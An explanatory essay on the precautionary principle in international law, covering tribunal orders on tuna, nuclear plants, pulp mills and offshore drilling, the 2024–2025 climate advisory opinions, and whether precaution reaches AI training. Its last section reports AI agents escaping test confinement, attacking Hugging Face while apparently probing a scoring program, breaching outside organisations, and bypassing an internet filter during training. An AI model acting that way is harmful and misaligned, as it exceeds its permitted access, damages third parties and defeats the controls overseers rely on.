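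The order came on 27 August, four weeks after the request. The judges voted 18 to 4 to hold Japan, Australia and New Zealand to their last agreed allocations, a total of 11,750 tonnes a year, and to count the 1999 experimental catch against those allocations. They also voted 20 to 2 to bar further experimental fishing unless the other parties agreed or the catch came out of the country's own allocation. Japan could therefore continue its research if its fleet caught less elsewhere. Because the judges used a figure that the three governments had once accepted, they did not have to decide how much fishing the stock could sustain.

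Urgency was the weakest part of the case. Japan had promised that the 1999 programme would end by 31 August, four days after the order, and arbitrators might have been ready to act before the next programme began. Treves thought the urgency requirement was met only in the light of a precautionary approach. In his view, the urgent need was to stop a trend towards collapse, even though no collapse was likely within months. The order never relies on the precautionary principle by name, but Schiffman (2005), in *Precautionary Approach at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, treats the order as a rare judicial statement on how the principle applies to marine conservation.

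The order lasted less than a year. On 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the three countries' tuna treaty did not let one party force another into binding proceedings. They revoked the order but added that the parties should not disregard its effects. Nobody ruled on whether the experiments were lawful. The order's catch cap had also depended on each country's own catch reports. In 2006 a review of Japanese markets suggested that the Japanese fleet had caught far more tuna than it reported over many years, and Japan accepted a cut in its allocation to 3,000 tonnes.

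### The nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield

Two years after the tuna order, Ireland asked ITLOS to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The plant was to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Britain had authorised it on 3 October 2001 and expected to start it around 20 December.

Ireland wanted the tribunal to suspend the authorisation and stop shipments of radioactive material connected with the plant. Its complaints included, according to ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), that Britain's 1993 environmental statement was inadequate and out of date, and that Britain had withheld information. Ireland also argued that commissioning was nearly irreversible, because once plutonium entered the system, Britain could not restore the plant to its earlier state just by adding no more. Britain answered that the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally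 small" and that it could undo the commissioning, though with technical and financial difficulty.

Ireland made a more ambitious argument from precaution than Australia and New Zealand had. It argued that the principle required Britain to show that the plant would do no harm, and that the tribunal should take this requirement into account when judging urgency. Of the three versions of the principle, Ireland wanted the proof version to apply at the interim stage. Britain said that Ireland had offered no proof of serious harm and that precaution did not apply on the facts.

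On 3 December ITLOS refused the suspension without ruling on these arguments about precaution. It found no urgent need for the measures in the short period before the arbitrators took over. The judges also recorded Britain's assurances that the plant would cause no additional sea transport of radioactive material and would export no fuel before October 2002. Although neither side had requested it, they unanimously ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor those effects, and devise measures to prevent pollution where appropriate. The judges again cited "prudence and caution", this time as a reason for cooperation.

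The two orders differ mainly because of what the parties had conceded. In 1999 everyone accepted that the tuna stock was in serious trouble, so the judges only had to decide whether to allow more pressure on it. In 2001 Britain denied that there was any appreciable danger, and Ireland had only weeks to show otherwise. Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum warned in a separate opinion that if precaution settled the matter, interim orders would become automatic whenever an applicant argued with some plausibility that the environment was at risk. Interim orders also have to respect the other side's rights, and the applicant may turn out to be wrong.

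Wolfrum's warning is serious, but a tribunal has options between automatic suspension and no suspension. In Ireland's case, it could have delayed the plant's start for the few weeks the arbitrators needed. The case never reached a decision on the evidence, partly because the European Court of Justice held in 2006 that Ireland should not have taken a dispute involving European law to outside arbitrators. Britain closed the plant for commercial reasons after the 2011 earthquake in Japan put business from its main customers in doubt.

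In 2003 Malaysia asked ITLOS to make Singapore suspend land reclamation near their shared waters. The tribunal did not order a suspension, but it told the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year. It also directed Singapore not to reclaim land in ways that might irreparably harm Malaysia's rights or seriously damage the sea. The governments settled in 2005 after the experts reported. The order required closer cooperation than the MOX order, which had left the exchange of information to the parties. A joint study also produces evidence that neither side controls.

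### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In May 2006 Argentina brought a case against Uruguay at the ICJ over two pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of the river that forms their border. It sued under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and asked the court to order Uruguay to suspend the mills' authorisations and construction.

The court refused Argentina's request on 13 July 2006, by 14 votes to 1. Argentina feared pollution from working mills, but neither mill would operate for at least a year, so the danger was not imminent. Argentina had also not shown that construction itself threatened irreparable damage to the environment. The judges added that Uruguay was building at its own risk, because the court could still rule against it after a mill was built. In January 2007 the court also refused Uruguay's request for an order that Argentina remove protesters blocking the bridges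 between the two countries, again finding no urgent need.

The Spanish backers of one mill abandoned it in September 2006 (Maljean-Dubois and Richard, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The other, built by the Finnish company Botnia, had been running since November 2007 when the court gave its judgment in April 2010 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and cooperate with Argentina before authorising the mills. But it also found that Argentina had not proved that the Botnia mill's pollution breached the treaty, and it rejected Argentina's demand that Uruguay dismantle the mill.

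Uruguay had therefore risked less by building than the 2006 order implied. Had the court found unlawful pollution, it might have ordered changes to the mill or even its closure. Instead, it found a procedural breach and considered a formal declaration sufficient. By then, Argentina could no longer benefit from the consultation that Uruguay had skipped. The timing also shows a difficulty with the urgency condition. In 2006, when a delay would have cost least, the harm was too distant for an order. As the mill neared completion, the harm came closer, but stopping would have cost more, and Argentina did not ask for an order again.

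### Oil drilling off Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

Ghana had licensed oil companies for years in an area of the Atlantic that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed. In 2015, a special chamber of ITLOS had to decide what activity to allow there until it drew the boundary between the two countries. Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to suspend all ongoing exploration and production in the area and issue no new permits, as ITLOS (2015) announced before the chamber issued its order.

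Côte d'Ivoire argued that Ghana's operations in the disputed area threatened serious pollution, but the chamber found too little evidence of an imminent risk. It did accept that drilling could cause another kind of irreparable harm, because drilling permanently changes the seabed and no payment could restore it if the area proved to be Ivorian.

The chamber still declined to suspend all activity. In its summary of the order of 25 April, ITLOS (2015) explains that a full suspension would place an "undue burden" on Ghana and could also harm the marine environment. Idle wells and equipment can deteriorate and leak. The chamber instead ordered Ghana to ensure that no new drilling took place, to monitor continuing work closely, and to prevent information from exploration being used to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage.

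This division between new and existing drilling suited the project already under way. Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015) reported that its main development in the area was more than 55 per cent complete, with all ten wells needed for first production already drilled. Thomas Mensah, a judge in the case, supported the order and, according to The Business Analyst's *As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015), said that Ghana had worked there for a long time with Côte d'Ivoire's full knowledge. A state that watches an industry grow for years before objecting will find it hard to obtain a complete stop.

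The freeze ended on 23 September 2017, when the chamber gave its final judgment and drew a boundary close to the one Ghana claimed. Ghana had gone without new wells for 29 months to protect a claim by Côte d'Ivoire that largely failed. Judges cannot avoid this kind of loss, because they must make interim orders before they know who is right, but they can limit it by ordering less than the applicant wants.

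### Who holds the evidence

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that the 1975 treaty's precautionary approach shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay, or at least divided it equally. The ICJ held that the party asserting a fact must prove it. Precaution may help judges interpret a treaty, but that does not by itself shift the burden. The judges added that a respondent should still cooperate by supplying evidence it holds that could help resolve the dispute.

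A dissenting ICJ judge had gone further fifteen years earlier, in a case about French nuclear tests. In June 1995, France announced that it would carry out eight underground tests at two Pacific atolls. New Zealand asked the ICJ to order France not to test, or at least not to test unless an environmental assessment first showed that the tests would not contaminate the sea with radioactive material. To bring the request, New Zealand had to reopen a 1973 case about French tests in the atmosphere, which the ICJ had ended in 1974 after France promised to move its tests underground.

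On 22 September 1995 the judges dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, they reasoned that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests, so only a return to atmospheric testing could reopen it. Because the court dismissed the main request, it also dismissed the request for interim measures, and it never examined the science.

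Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, thought that New Zealand had made a sufficient initial case. In his dissent, which the ICJ (1995) published with the order, he observed that the state causing environmental damage may hold most of the information needed to prove or disprove it. New Zealand had produced what it could, while France held the data from its own tests. He saw the precautionary principle as the law's response to this problem, since it allowed a court to act provisionally against the threatened damage until full scientific evidence refuted the claim.

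Under this approach, the applicant must first present some evidence, and the respondent must then answer it or accept an interim restraint. The restraint would last only as long as the respondent withheld its data. Weeramantry pointed out that France could carry out an assessment, and that if the tests were as safe as France said, the results would defeat New Zealand's claim. His proposal is weaker where the respondent does not have the answer either, because disclosing data cannot then lift the order, and an interim restraint could last as long as the research did.

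Weeramantry also criticised the majority's reading of the 1974 judgment. He wrote that if a village elder orders a man to drop the sword he is using to threaten his neighbour, the man cannot claim the right to use a club. France had changed its testing method, but New Zealand's concern was still radioactive contamination. Judges can more easily apply an order that specifies the method and not the harm, but a government can also get round it more easily.

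France carried out six of the eight planned tests and finished in January 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency then studied the atolls at France's request and reported in 1998 that the remaining radioactivity had no significance for human health. The result supports France's confidence, but it came too late to affect the tests.

The 2010 ruling is the leading authority and goes against Weeramantry on the burden of proof. But a treaty can set a different rule, and Weeramantry himself cited one from the OSPAR Convention on the north-east Atlantic. It required France or Britain, if either wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea, to report studies showing that this would cause no hazard to health or marine life.

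The ruling on the burden of proof also matters less if judges can test the evidence themselves, which they did not do particularly well in 2010. Both sides submitted a vast amount of scientific material. Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented partly because the court weighed it without appointing independent experts, although its statute allows it to appoint them. An applicant that bears the burden of proof needs these experts most, since it usually has less access to the site and the data.

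### Why judges prefer a cap or a freeze

Courts have sometimes ordered a complete stop. In June 1973 the ICJ told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on New Zealand's territory, before deciding whether it had jurisdiction. France refused to take part in the case and continued atmospheric tests until 1974. In 2013 the court ordered Nicaragua to leave a disputed wetland alone and to fill in a trench it had dug across a beach. Satellite images showed the trench, which the rainy season threatened to extend to the sea, possibly altering the river's course. This evidence of imminent harm was far more direct than anything Ireland or Argentina could offer.

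Where experts disagree about the harm itself, tribunals have been more willing to hold an activity at its existing level. The tuna quotas and the distinction between old and new wells gave judges a limit they could apply without choosing between the parties' scientists. Such a limit spares the applicant additional harm and lets the respondent keep what it has already built. But it does little to restrain an activity that has not started. The MOX plant and the Botnia mill had no existing output to cap, and both opened on their operators' schedule.

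Any generalisation here must be cautious, because there are only a handful of cases and several ended without a decision on the science. Under these rulings, a state may obtain a binding interim order before scientists agree if it shows a plausible right and a real risk of irreparable harm before the final decision. The order will more often cap or freeze the activity than end it. To win the case itself, the state must still prove the facts it relies on, unless a treaty places that burden on the other side.

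## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

A state that wants an interim order must show that the harm could come before the judgment. Climate change does its damage over decades, and no single country causes it. Small island states that expect to lose land to the sea therefore asked international courts instead for advisory opinions on what the law already requires every state to do about greenhouse gas emissions. An advisory opinion requires no defendant and no proof of urgency. It is not binding, but governments and judges treat it as strong evidence of what the law is.

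ITLOS gave its climate advisory opinion on 21 May 2024, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its opinion on 3 July 2025, and the ICJ followed on 23 July 2025. The Cartagena Protocol and Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement permit a government to act on incomplete science. The climate opinions go further and make precaution part of a government's obligations.

### Greenhouse gases as marine pollution

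The first request came from a commission that island governments, including Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda, had set up in October 2021. The commission asked what UNCLOS requires, although the treaty mentions neither climate change nor precaution. ITLOS held in *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution of the marine environment, so Article 194 obliges states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them.

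Governments disagreed about whether science alone determines which measures are necessary. Some argued that states must do whatever it takes to keep warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Others replied that this would turn a scientific finding into a legal duty. The tribunal held that science is crucial, but that states should also weigh international rules and their own means. It held that "necessary" has an objective meaning, so governments cannot each decide for themselves what is necessary. A state also cannot satisfy UNCLOS simply by complying with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty under which each country sets its own targets.

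In its 2024 opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that "scientific certainty is not required" and that, without it, states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas emissions. It found the approach implicit in UNCLOS's definition of pollution, which covers potential as well as actual harm.

The opinions also strengthened the link between precaution and the duty of due diligence. The Seabed Disputes Chamber said in 2011 that a state breaches this duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. Under the 2024 opinion, a state also breaches it by failing to account adequately for the risks, even when the evidence of their probability and severity is insufficient. A government could perhaps have met the 2011 wording by considering a risk and then doing very little, but that would be harder to defend under the newer wording.

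The tribunal also said that precaution may narrow a government's freedom to skip an environmental assessment. UNCLOS requires one when a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harm to the sea, and the word "reasonable" leaves room for judgement.

### The customary duty to prevent harm

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ the wider question of what international law as a whole requires states to do about the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The court answered unanimously in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

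The answer depends largely on a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty began in a dispute about a smelter in Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged property in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to injure another with fumes, if the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The ICJ later extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control and applied it in the pulp mills case.

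The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as a smelter's fumes, and cannot apply to a global process with countless sources. It held that a risk of significant harm triggers the duty, even if no harm has yet occurred. The risk may also come from many small contributions, so a state must consider how its activities add to everyone else's.

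A state's duty to prevent climate harm is a duty of conduct, not of result, like a sponsoring state's duty over seabed mining. The state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm. ITLOS described the duty under UNCLOS in the same way.

### What decides how much effort is enough

The ICJ listed seven considerations that help to fix the standard of due diligence:

- whether the state has suitable laws and enforces them;
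- the scientific and technical information available;
- international rules and standards, including non-binding ones;
- the state's capabilities;
- precaution;
- whether the state has assessed the risks beforehand;
- whether it has notified and consulted other states where necessary.

The standard of due diligence rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, new knowledge, and a state's wealth. ITLOS added that irreversible damage calls for a stringent standard, and cited the ICJ's observation in the 1997 dam case that compensation often cannot repair environmental harm.

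The ICJ said that states must actively seek the information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, so a government cannot hold itself to a lower standard by avoiding research. A poor state that cannot obtain or use that information may have an excuse.

When an energy company asks a government for a licence to open a gas field, the government must consider the cumulative effect of emissions, even if the field alone would barely change the climate. If the project is a particularly significant source of emissions, the government must assess it before deciding, and the assessment may need to cover emissions from the gas that customers will burn. If the government grants the licence, it needs rules on emissions and inspectors who check that the company obeys them.

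A state that had no rules, or never enforced them, is responsible for its own failure to regulate, but a state that properly supervised a company has not breached its duty if the company breaks the rules anyway. The ICJ therefore did not have to treat a private company's emissions as the state's own acts. The duty is useful against industries that private firms dominate, because a government cannot defend itself by saying that it did not emit the gas.

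The court said that granting exploration licences may be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate. It did not say that every new licence is unlawful, so a government might comply by approving a smaller field or requiring emission cuts elsewhere. The government would have to refuse the licence only if nothing less amounted to a proper effort.

### Where the ICJ placed precaution

The ICJ used precaution twice in its reasoning. It first called precaution one of several guiding principles for interpreting and applying the relevant rules, along with sustainable development and fairness between generations. It declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as one, since the climate treaties do not mention it.

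Precaution is also one of the considerations that set the standard of due diligence. The court endorsed the Seabed Disputes Chamber's statement about plausible indications of risk and concluded that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in determining what the customary duty requires.

The court said that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, but only that they "should" not refrain from or delay action where the science is uncertain. It restated Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and kept its conditions about damage and cost.

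Neither the ICJ nor ITLOS declared precaution a customary rule, though ITLOS repeated the Chamber's 2011 remark about a trend towards custom. The older argument about precaution's status now matters less, because if precaution helps to define a duty that is already customary, a state can breach that duty by ignoring an uncertain risk.

The customary duty still applies to states that leave the climate treaties, including the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The ICJ said that a state outside these treaties must show that its policies meet its customary obligations. That is a heavier burden than Uruguay had in the pulp mills case, where Argentina had to prove the facts it alleged.

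### Irreversible harm and human rights

In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court how the climate emergency affects states' duties to protect human rights. The court had already said in a 2017 opinion that states must take precautions to protect the rights to life and personal integrity against possible serious or irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. This made the risk to people, as well as to the environment, a reason for precaution, but only where the harm would reach people through the environment.

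The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2025 opinion recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment (JURIST, *Inter-American court affirms legal right to a healthy climate*, 2025). Celorio (2025) writes in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* that the court set an "enhanced" standard of due diligence for states' response. According to *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), by the human rights organisation CEJIL, the judges warned that warming above 1.5°C could set off tipping points with irreversible effects, and called on states to cut emissions rapidly because of that risk. Because nobody can say exactly when a tipping point will arrive, the warning resembles the reasoning in Principle 15 more closely than a finding about damage already done.

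A majority of the Inter-American Court's judges went further on irreversibility, holding that the ban on human conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends is a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by treaty. This is the most far-reaching statement in the three opinions, and the least secure, because some of the court's judges dissented and the ICJ did not adopt the idea three weeks later. The ICJ instead described the duty to protect the climate as one that every state owes to all the others. Any state may therefore demand that another stop a breach, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself.

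The Inter-American Court's authority is also regional. The United States and Canada have not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty the court interprets.

### How much the opinions say about thin evidence

All three courts relied on unusually strong science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews published research, had concluded that human activity has "unequivocally" caused global warming. The governments that took part in the ICJ proceedings agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science, and most of those in the ITLOS proceedings called them authoritative. The judges did not have to choose between rival experts, unlike the WTO panels on hormones and the sandeel tribunal.

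The ICJ tied its strict standard to the certainty of the climate evidence. It called the risk to the climate "indisputably established" and said that due diligence becomes more demanding when generally accepted evidence makes significant harm highly probable. By the same reasoning, weaker evidence could support a weaker standard. Because the climate evidence was so strong, the courts did not need their statements about uncertainty to settle the main questions, and those statements are therefore less persuasive as a guide to cases where the evidence is poor.

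The opinions also leave unclear how to treat an unlikely catastrophe. ITLOS and the ICJ both said that probability and severity count together, but neither explained how to combine them, and for greenhouse gas emissions both are high. One judge could conclude from the courts' language that a one per cent chance of an irreversible disaster deserves more effort than a likely but repairable harm, while another could decide that such an uncertain risk requires only monitoring and more research.

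It is also unclear how the law treats risks that never turn into harm. In 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. In 2025 the court said that responsibility does not depend on showing damage, and that failing to regulate emissions or carry out an assessment can be wrongful. But it also described the wrongful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system". The judges did not need to reconcile these statements because the harm had already begun. A state that fails to assess a risk seems to breach its duty immediately. It is less certain that a state breaches the wider duty to prevent harm if it recklessly takes a risk and no harm follows.

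None of the courts ordered any activity to stop, because an advisory opinion cannot do so. The ICJ said that the consequences of a breach depend on the particular breach and harm. It explained in general terms that a state must end a continuing breach, which could mean revoking laws or other official measures. It also said that a court with jurisdiction could order a state to replace an inadequate climate plan. Lawyers have criticized the ITLOS opinion for leaving states' duties vague, and the same criticism applies to the ICJ's list of considerations. Because the duties are vague, a government that has taken some action can usually argue that it has met them.

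### Use of the opinions since

The island governments planned for one opinion to build on another. When they approved the request to ITLOS in August 2022, they also backed Vanuatu's campaign for an ICJ opinion and offered legal help with submissions to the court. The ICJ then relied on the ITLOS opinion repeatedly, including on the strict standard of diligence, the use of both probability and severity to assess risk, and the need to count cumulative effects. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for a climate opinion.

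The European Court of Human Rights offers a better test because it had to decide an actual dispute. Greenpeace and several young Norwegians had challenged oil and gas exploration licences that Norway granted in the Barents Sea in 2016. In its October 2025 judgment, the court drew on the climate opinions in explaining that a government's assessment before it allows production must estimate the emissions from burning the oil and gas, including abroad. But the court found no violation, because Norway could still make that assessment before approving production, and the licences stood.

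After these opinions, a state with plausible indications that an activity under its control may cause significant environmental harm cannot wait for certainty before acting. It must investigate the risk, regulate the private companies involved, and do more as the possible harm becomes more likely or more severe. It can usually choose which measures to take, and would have to halt the activity only if nothing milder could adequately address the risk.

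## Whether precautionary law reaches the training of an AI model

Judges and treaty negotiators have applied precaution to food, wildlife, the sea and the climate, and AI training belongs to none of these fields. Druzin and colleagues make the fullest argument that the law reaches it all the same. They reason in four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment.
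2. Advanced AI threatens serious and irreversible harm, so the principle applies to it.
3. The right to life obliges states to act against grave threats to people, even uncertain ones.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development, including development by private companies.

Their subject is the risk that AI causes human extinction, which they say existing laws on matters such as privacy and consumer safety do not address. They do not argue for a halt, and they leave the form of regulation to other lawyers. Using their argument to support a halt would require a fifth step.

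### Precaution outside environmental law

The first step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is that precaution extends beyond the environment to human health. They point to agreements that protect health, including the 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, the Cartagena Protocol and the SPS Agreement. They also cite *Artegodan*, a European case about slimming drugs, in which the judges held that precaution covers health and consumer safety, although the EU treaties mention it only for the environment. Their other argument is historical. The Rio Declaration opens by placing human beings at the centre of its concerns, and governments had linked the environment to the right to life in a 1972 declaration. If governments adopted precaution to protect people, they argue, it should also cover a technology that threatens people directly.

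These examples show that states can extend precaution when they choose to, but each extension came through a treaty or a regional legal system, and most concerned particular kinds of product. Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), defines the general duty as one to act on reasonable grounds for concern about "serious and/or irreversible harm to the environment". Two years earlier he had written that general international law confines the principle to the environment, a view that Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. His limit carries weight because few scholars have done more to show that precaution binds states. In the hormones ruling, the Appellate Body also thought the principle least settled outside environmental law.

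Trouwborst also distinguishes a legal principle from the reasoning behind it. Anyone can reason that prevention is better than cure, in medicine for example, but the legal principle of prevention applies mainly to the environment. The same distinction weakens the case for applying the precautionary principle to AI. By his account, states adopted precaution because environmental harm turned out to be graver and harder to undo than they had thought, and because natural systems are too complex to predict well. Both reasons fit frontier AI reasonably well, but that does not show that states have extended the principle to it.

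One reply is that international law often covers inventions its drafters never imagined. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, calls this "evolutionary interpretation" and notes that the ICJ has applied the law on the use of force to every kind of weapon. This approach works well for rules that are already general. It can bring a new machine under a rule about environmental harm, but it cannot easily extend that rule to harm of any kind.

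The word "environment" can be read broadly. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". If someone used an AI model to design and release a harmful organism, or if a model sabotaged a chemical plant, the damage would be environmental even in a narrow sense. A state could cite Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration against those risks without stretching its meaning. The principle would not cover a model that took control of financial or military systems without damaging the natural environment.

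### A threat that experts dispute

Druzin and colleagues sort technological risks into three groups: those that scientists agree exist, those they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and those whose existence they dispute. Druzin and colleagues put the extinction risk from AI in the disputed group and argue that the alarm of many leading experts is enough for it to qualify as a threat of "serious or irreversible damage".

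Extinction is irreversible, so the severity of the harm is not in doubt. The harder question is whether AI training poses a "threat" of it. Under Trouwborst's definition, states may be uncertain about the cause, extent or probability of the harm, but they still need reasonable grounds for concern, based on the best information available. Expert alarm is one such ground, and it would be stronger if the experts could point to research on a specific route from a training run to the harm. The growing body of capability measurements may or may not provide that research.

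But requiring proof would be absurd here. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, when the science of warming was less settled, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." That danger is why the standard must be lower than proof, but it doesn't establish how much lower. If the size of the feared disaster were enough by itself, a government could halt any activity by imagining a terrible enough result.

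### The right to life

Human rights law has a practical appeal for Druzin and colleagues because courts and expert committees can already hear complaints under it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions all protect the right to life. Under them, governments must not kill arbitrarily and must protect people from threats that others create. The treaties do not bind companies directly, so they could reach a private AI developer only through the government's duty to protect.

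The threat need not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible after mudslides hit a town whose officials had ignored warnings. The Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the Covenant, says in its General Comment 36 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can breach the right to life even if no one dies. The comment endorses a precautionary approach, but only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

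The individual cases give less support than the general comment. Druzin and colleagues rely on *Daniel Billy v Australia*, in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, to show that a threat can count even if it is 10 to 15 years away. The Committee did consider a threat that distant, but in 2022 it found no breach of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It did find that Australia had breached the islanders' rights to their home, private and family life, and culture.

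*Tătar v Romania* (2009) is the European judgment closest to the argument for halting AI training on uncertain evidence. A father and son lived near a gold-processing plant that used sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam at the site broke and released contaminated water into rivers. The son had asthma, and the judges found no proof that the cyanide had worsened it. They still held Romania responsible, citing the precautionary principle, because officials had not properly assessed the plant's risks or informed the people living nearby.

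The case shows that a government can violate human rights by failing to assess a hazard, even if the applicants cannot prove that it made them ill. The judges decided it on the right to private and family life, as Druzin and colleagues say when they introduce the case, though they then list it among authorities on the right to life. The case also concerned environmental harm from a familiar poison that had already spilled. A government that let companies train frontier models without assessing the dangers would be in a similar position only if someone could show that the dangers were as concrete.

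The European Court of Human Rights has usually found a breach of the right to life where officials had a specific warning. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of such an explosion. In cases about police protection, the court asks whether officials knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues consider that test too restrictive for threats to a whole society, and the judgments on dangerous activities give their view some support. Even so, a general warning about future AI models is much less specific than the report on the Istanbul tip.

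The duty may also not extend to people in other countries. An AI catastrophe would probably hurt people far from the data centre, and Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to show that states are responsible for harm abroad that starts on their territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions. Victims may have no forum for claims against the United States and China, which have the leading AI industries. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not accept individual complaints under it, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

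### From a duty to regulate to a duty to halt

The European Court of Human Rights has said that the right to life requires states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities and to compel operators to protect people. If this duty applies to frontier AI, states would have to license each large training run and require inspections and a public account of the risks. But governments can choose their means of protecting people, so a state that took all these steps could argue strongly that it had met the duty without halting training.

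Druzin and colleagues come closest to proposing a halt when they argue for placing the burden of proof on developers and keeping AI products off the market until their possible effects, including the risk of extinction, are fully understood. They concede that shifting the burden does not yet have enough international support. Their proposal would also take effect when a product goes on sale, after the company has finished training the model.

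To justify it, they quote an explanatory report by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, on its AI treaty. They quote it as saying that developers can address the risks of AI only at the design stage, but the original says this only of "certain risks". The Council of Europe instead encourages governments to set up controlled environments in which companies develop, train and test systems under official supervision. It also warns that without room for responsible innovation, more reckless approaches could take over. The passage supports supervised training better than it supports a stop.

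The other obstacle is the cost of halting training. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of strong precaution who accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. But he also wants regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. On that approach, before halting training, a government would need to explain why licensing, isolating computers or limiting release would not work.

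Trouwborst calls a moratorium "the most obviously precautionary measure", but he considers any measure adequate if it is effective and proportional to the risk. He also says governments must review a measure regularly and keep it no longer than necessary. Extinction is as grave as a risk can be, which would favour strict measures. But he measures risk by probability as well as gravity, and nobody has established the probability that AI will cause extinction.

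### Whether training can do harm by itself

A preliminary objection is that training a model harms nobody, because it only produces a large file of numbers. On this view, harm begins when people use the model, so the law should restrict use. Governments have mostly taken this approach. Lee, a law professor in Seoul, explains in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026) that regulators have generally fitted AI into existing law as a tool, with people making the final decisions and taking responsibility. Lee adds that this arrangement works only while AI stays within the limits people set for it.

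The objection is strongest for pre-training, usually the first stage. Engineers feed the model large amounts of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal values until the model predicts the next word or fragment well. The model does nothing else during this stage. Training uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but the model has no means of acting on another computer.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, often on a computer it can operate. A program scores each attempt and adjusts the model's numerical values to make successful behaviour more likely. Engineers try to confine these attempts to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. Developers also test models during and after training, and some tests involve breaking into practice targets.

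In July 2026, models under test at the American company OpenAI escaped confinement and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working without close supervision, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

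Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article, describes the agents as breaking out of a training environment, but METR places the attack in an evaluation of hacking skills. The difference matters because a ban on new training runs would not have prevented a company from testing a model it had already trained. Incidents that Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed the same month also happened during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations because the tests were misconfigured.

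On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a wider pause covering "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a finished model).

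Of the two OpenAI incidents, the attack on Hugging Face did serious damage but happened during a test, and the September training run produced only an unauthorised query. Together they still weaken the claim that harm starts when customers use a product, because nobody outside the company was using these models. They also suggest a milder measure than a halt, cutting the computers off from the internet more thoroughly. Supporters of a halt can answer that OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents both times and failed.

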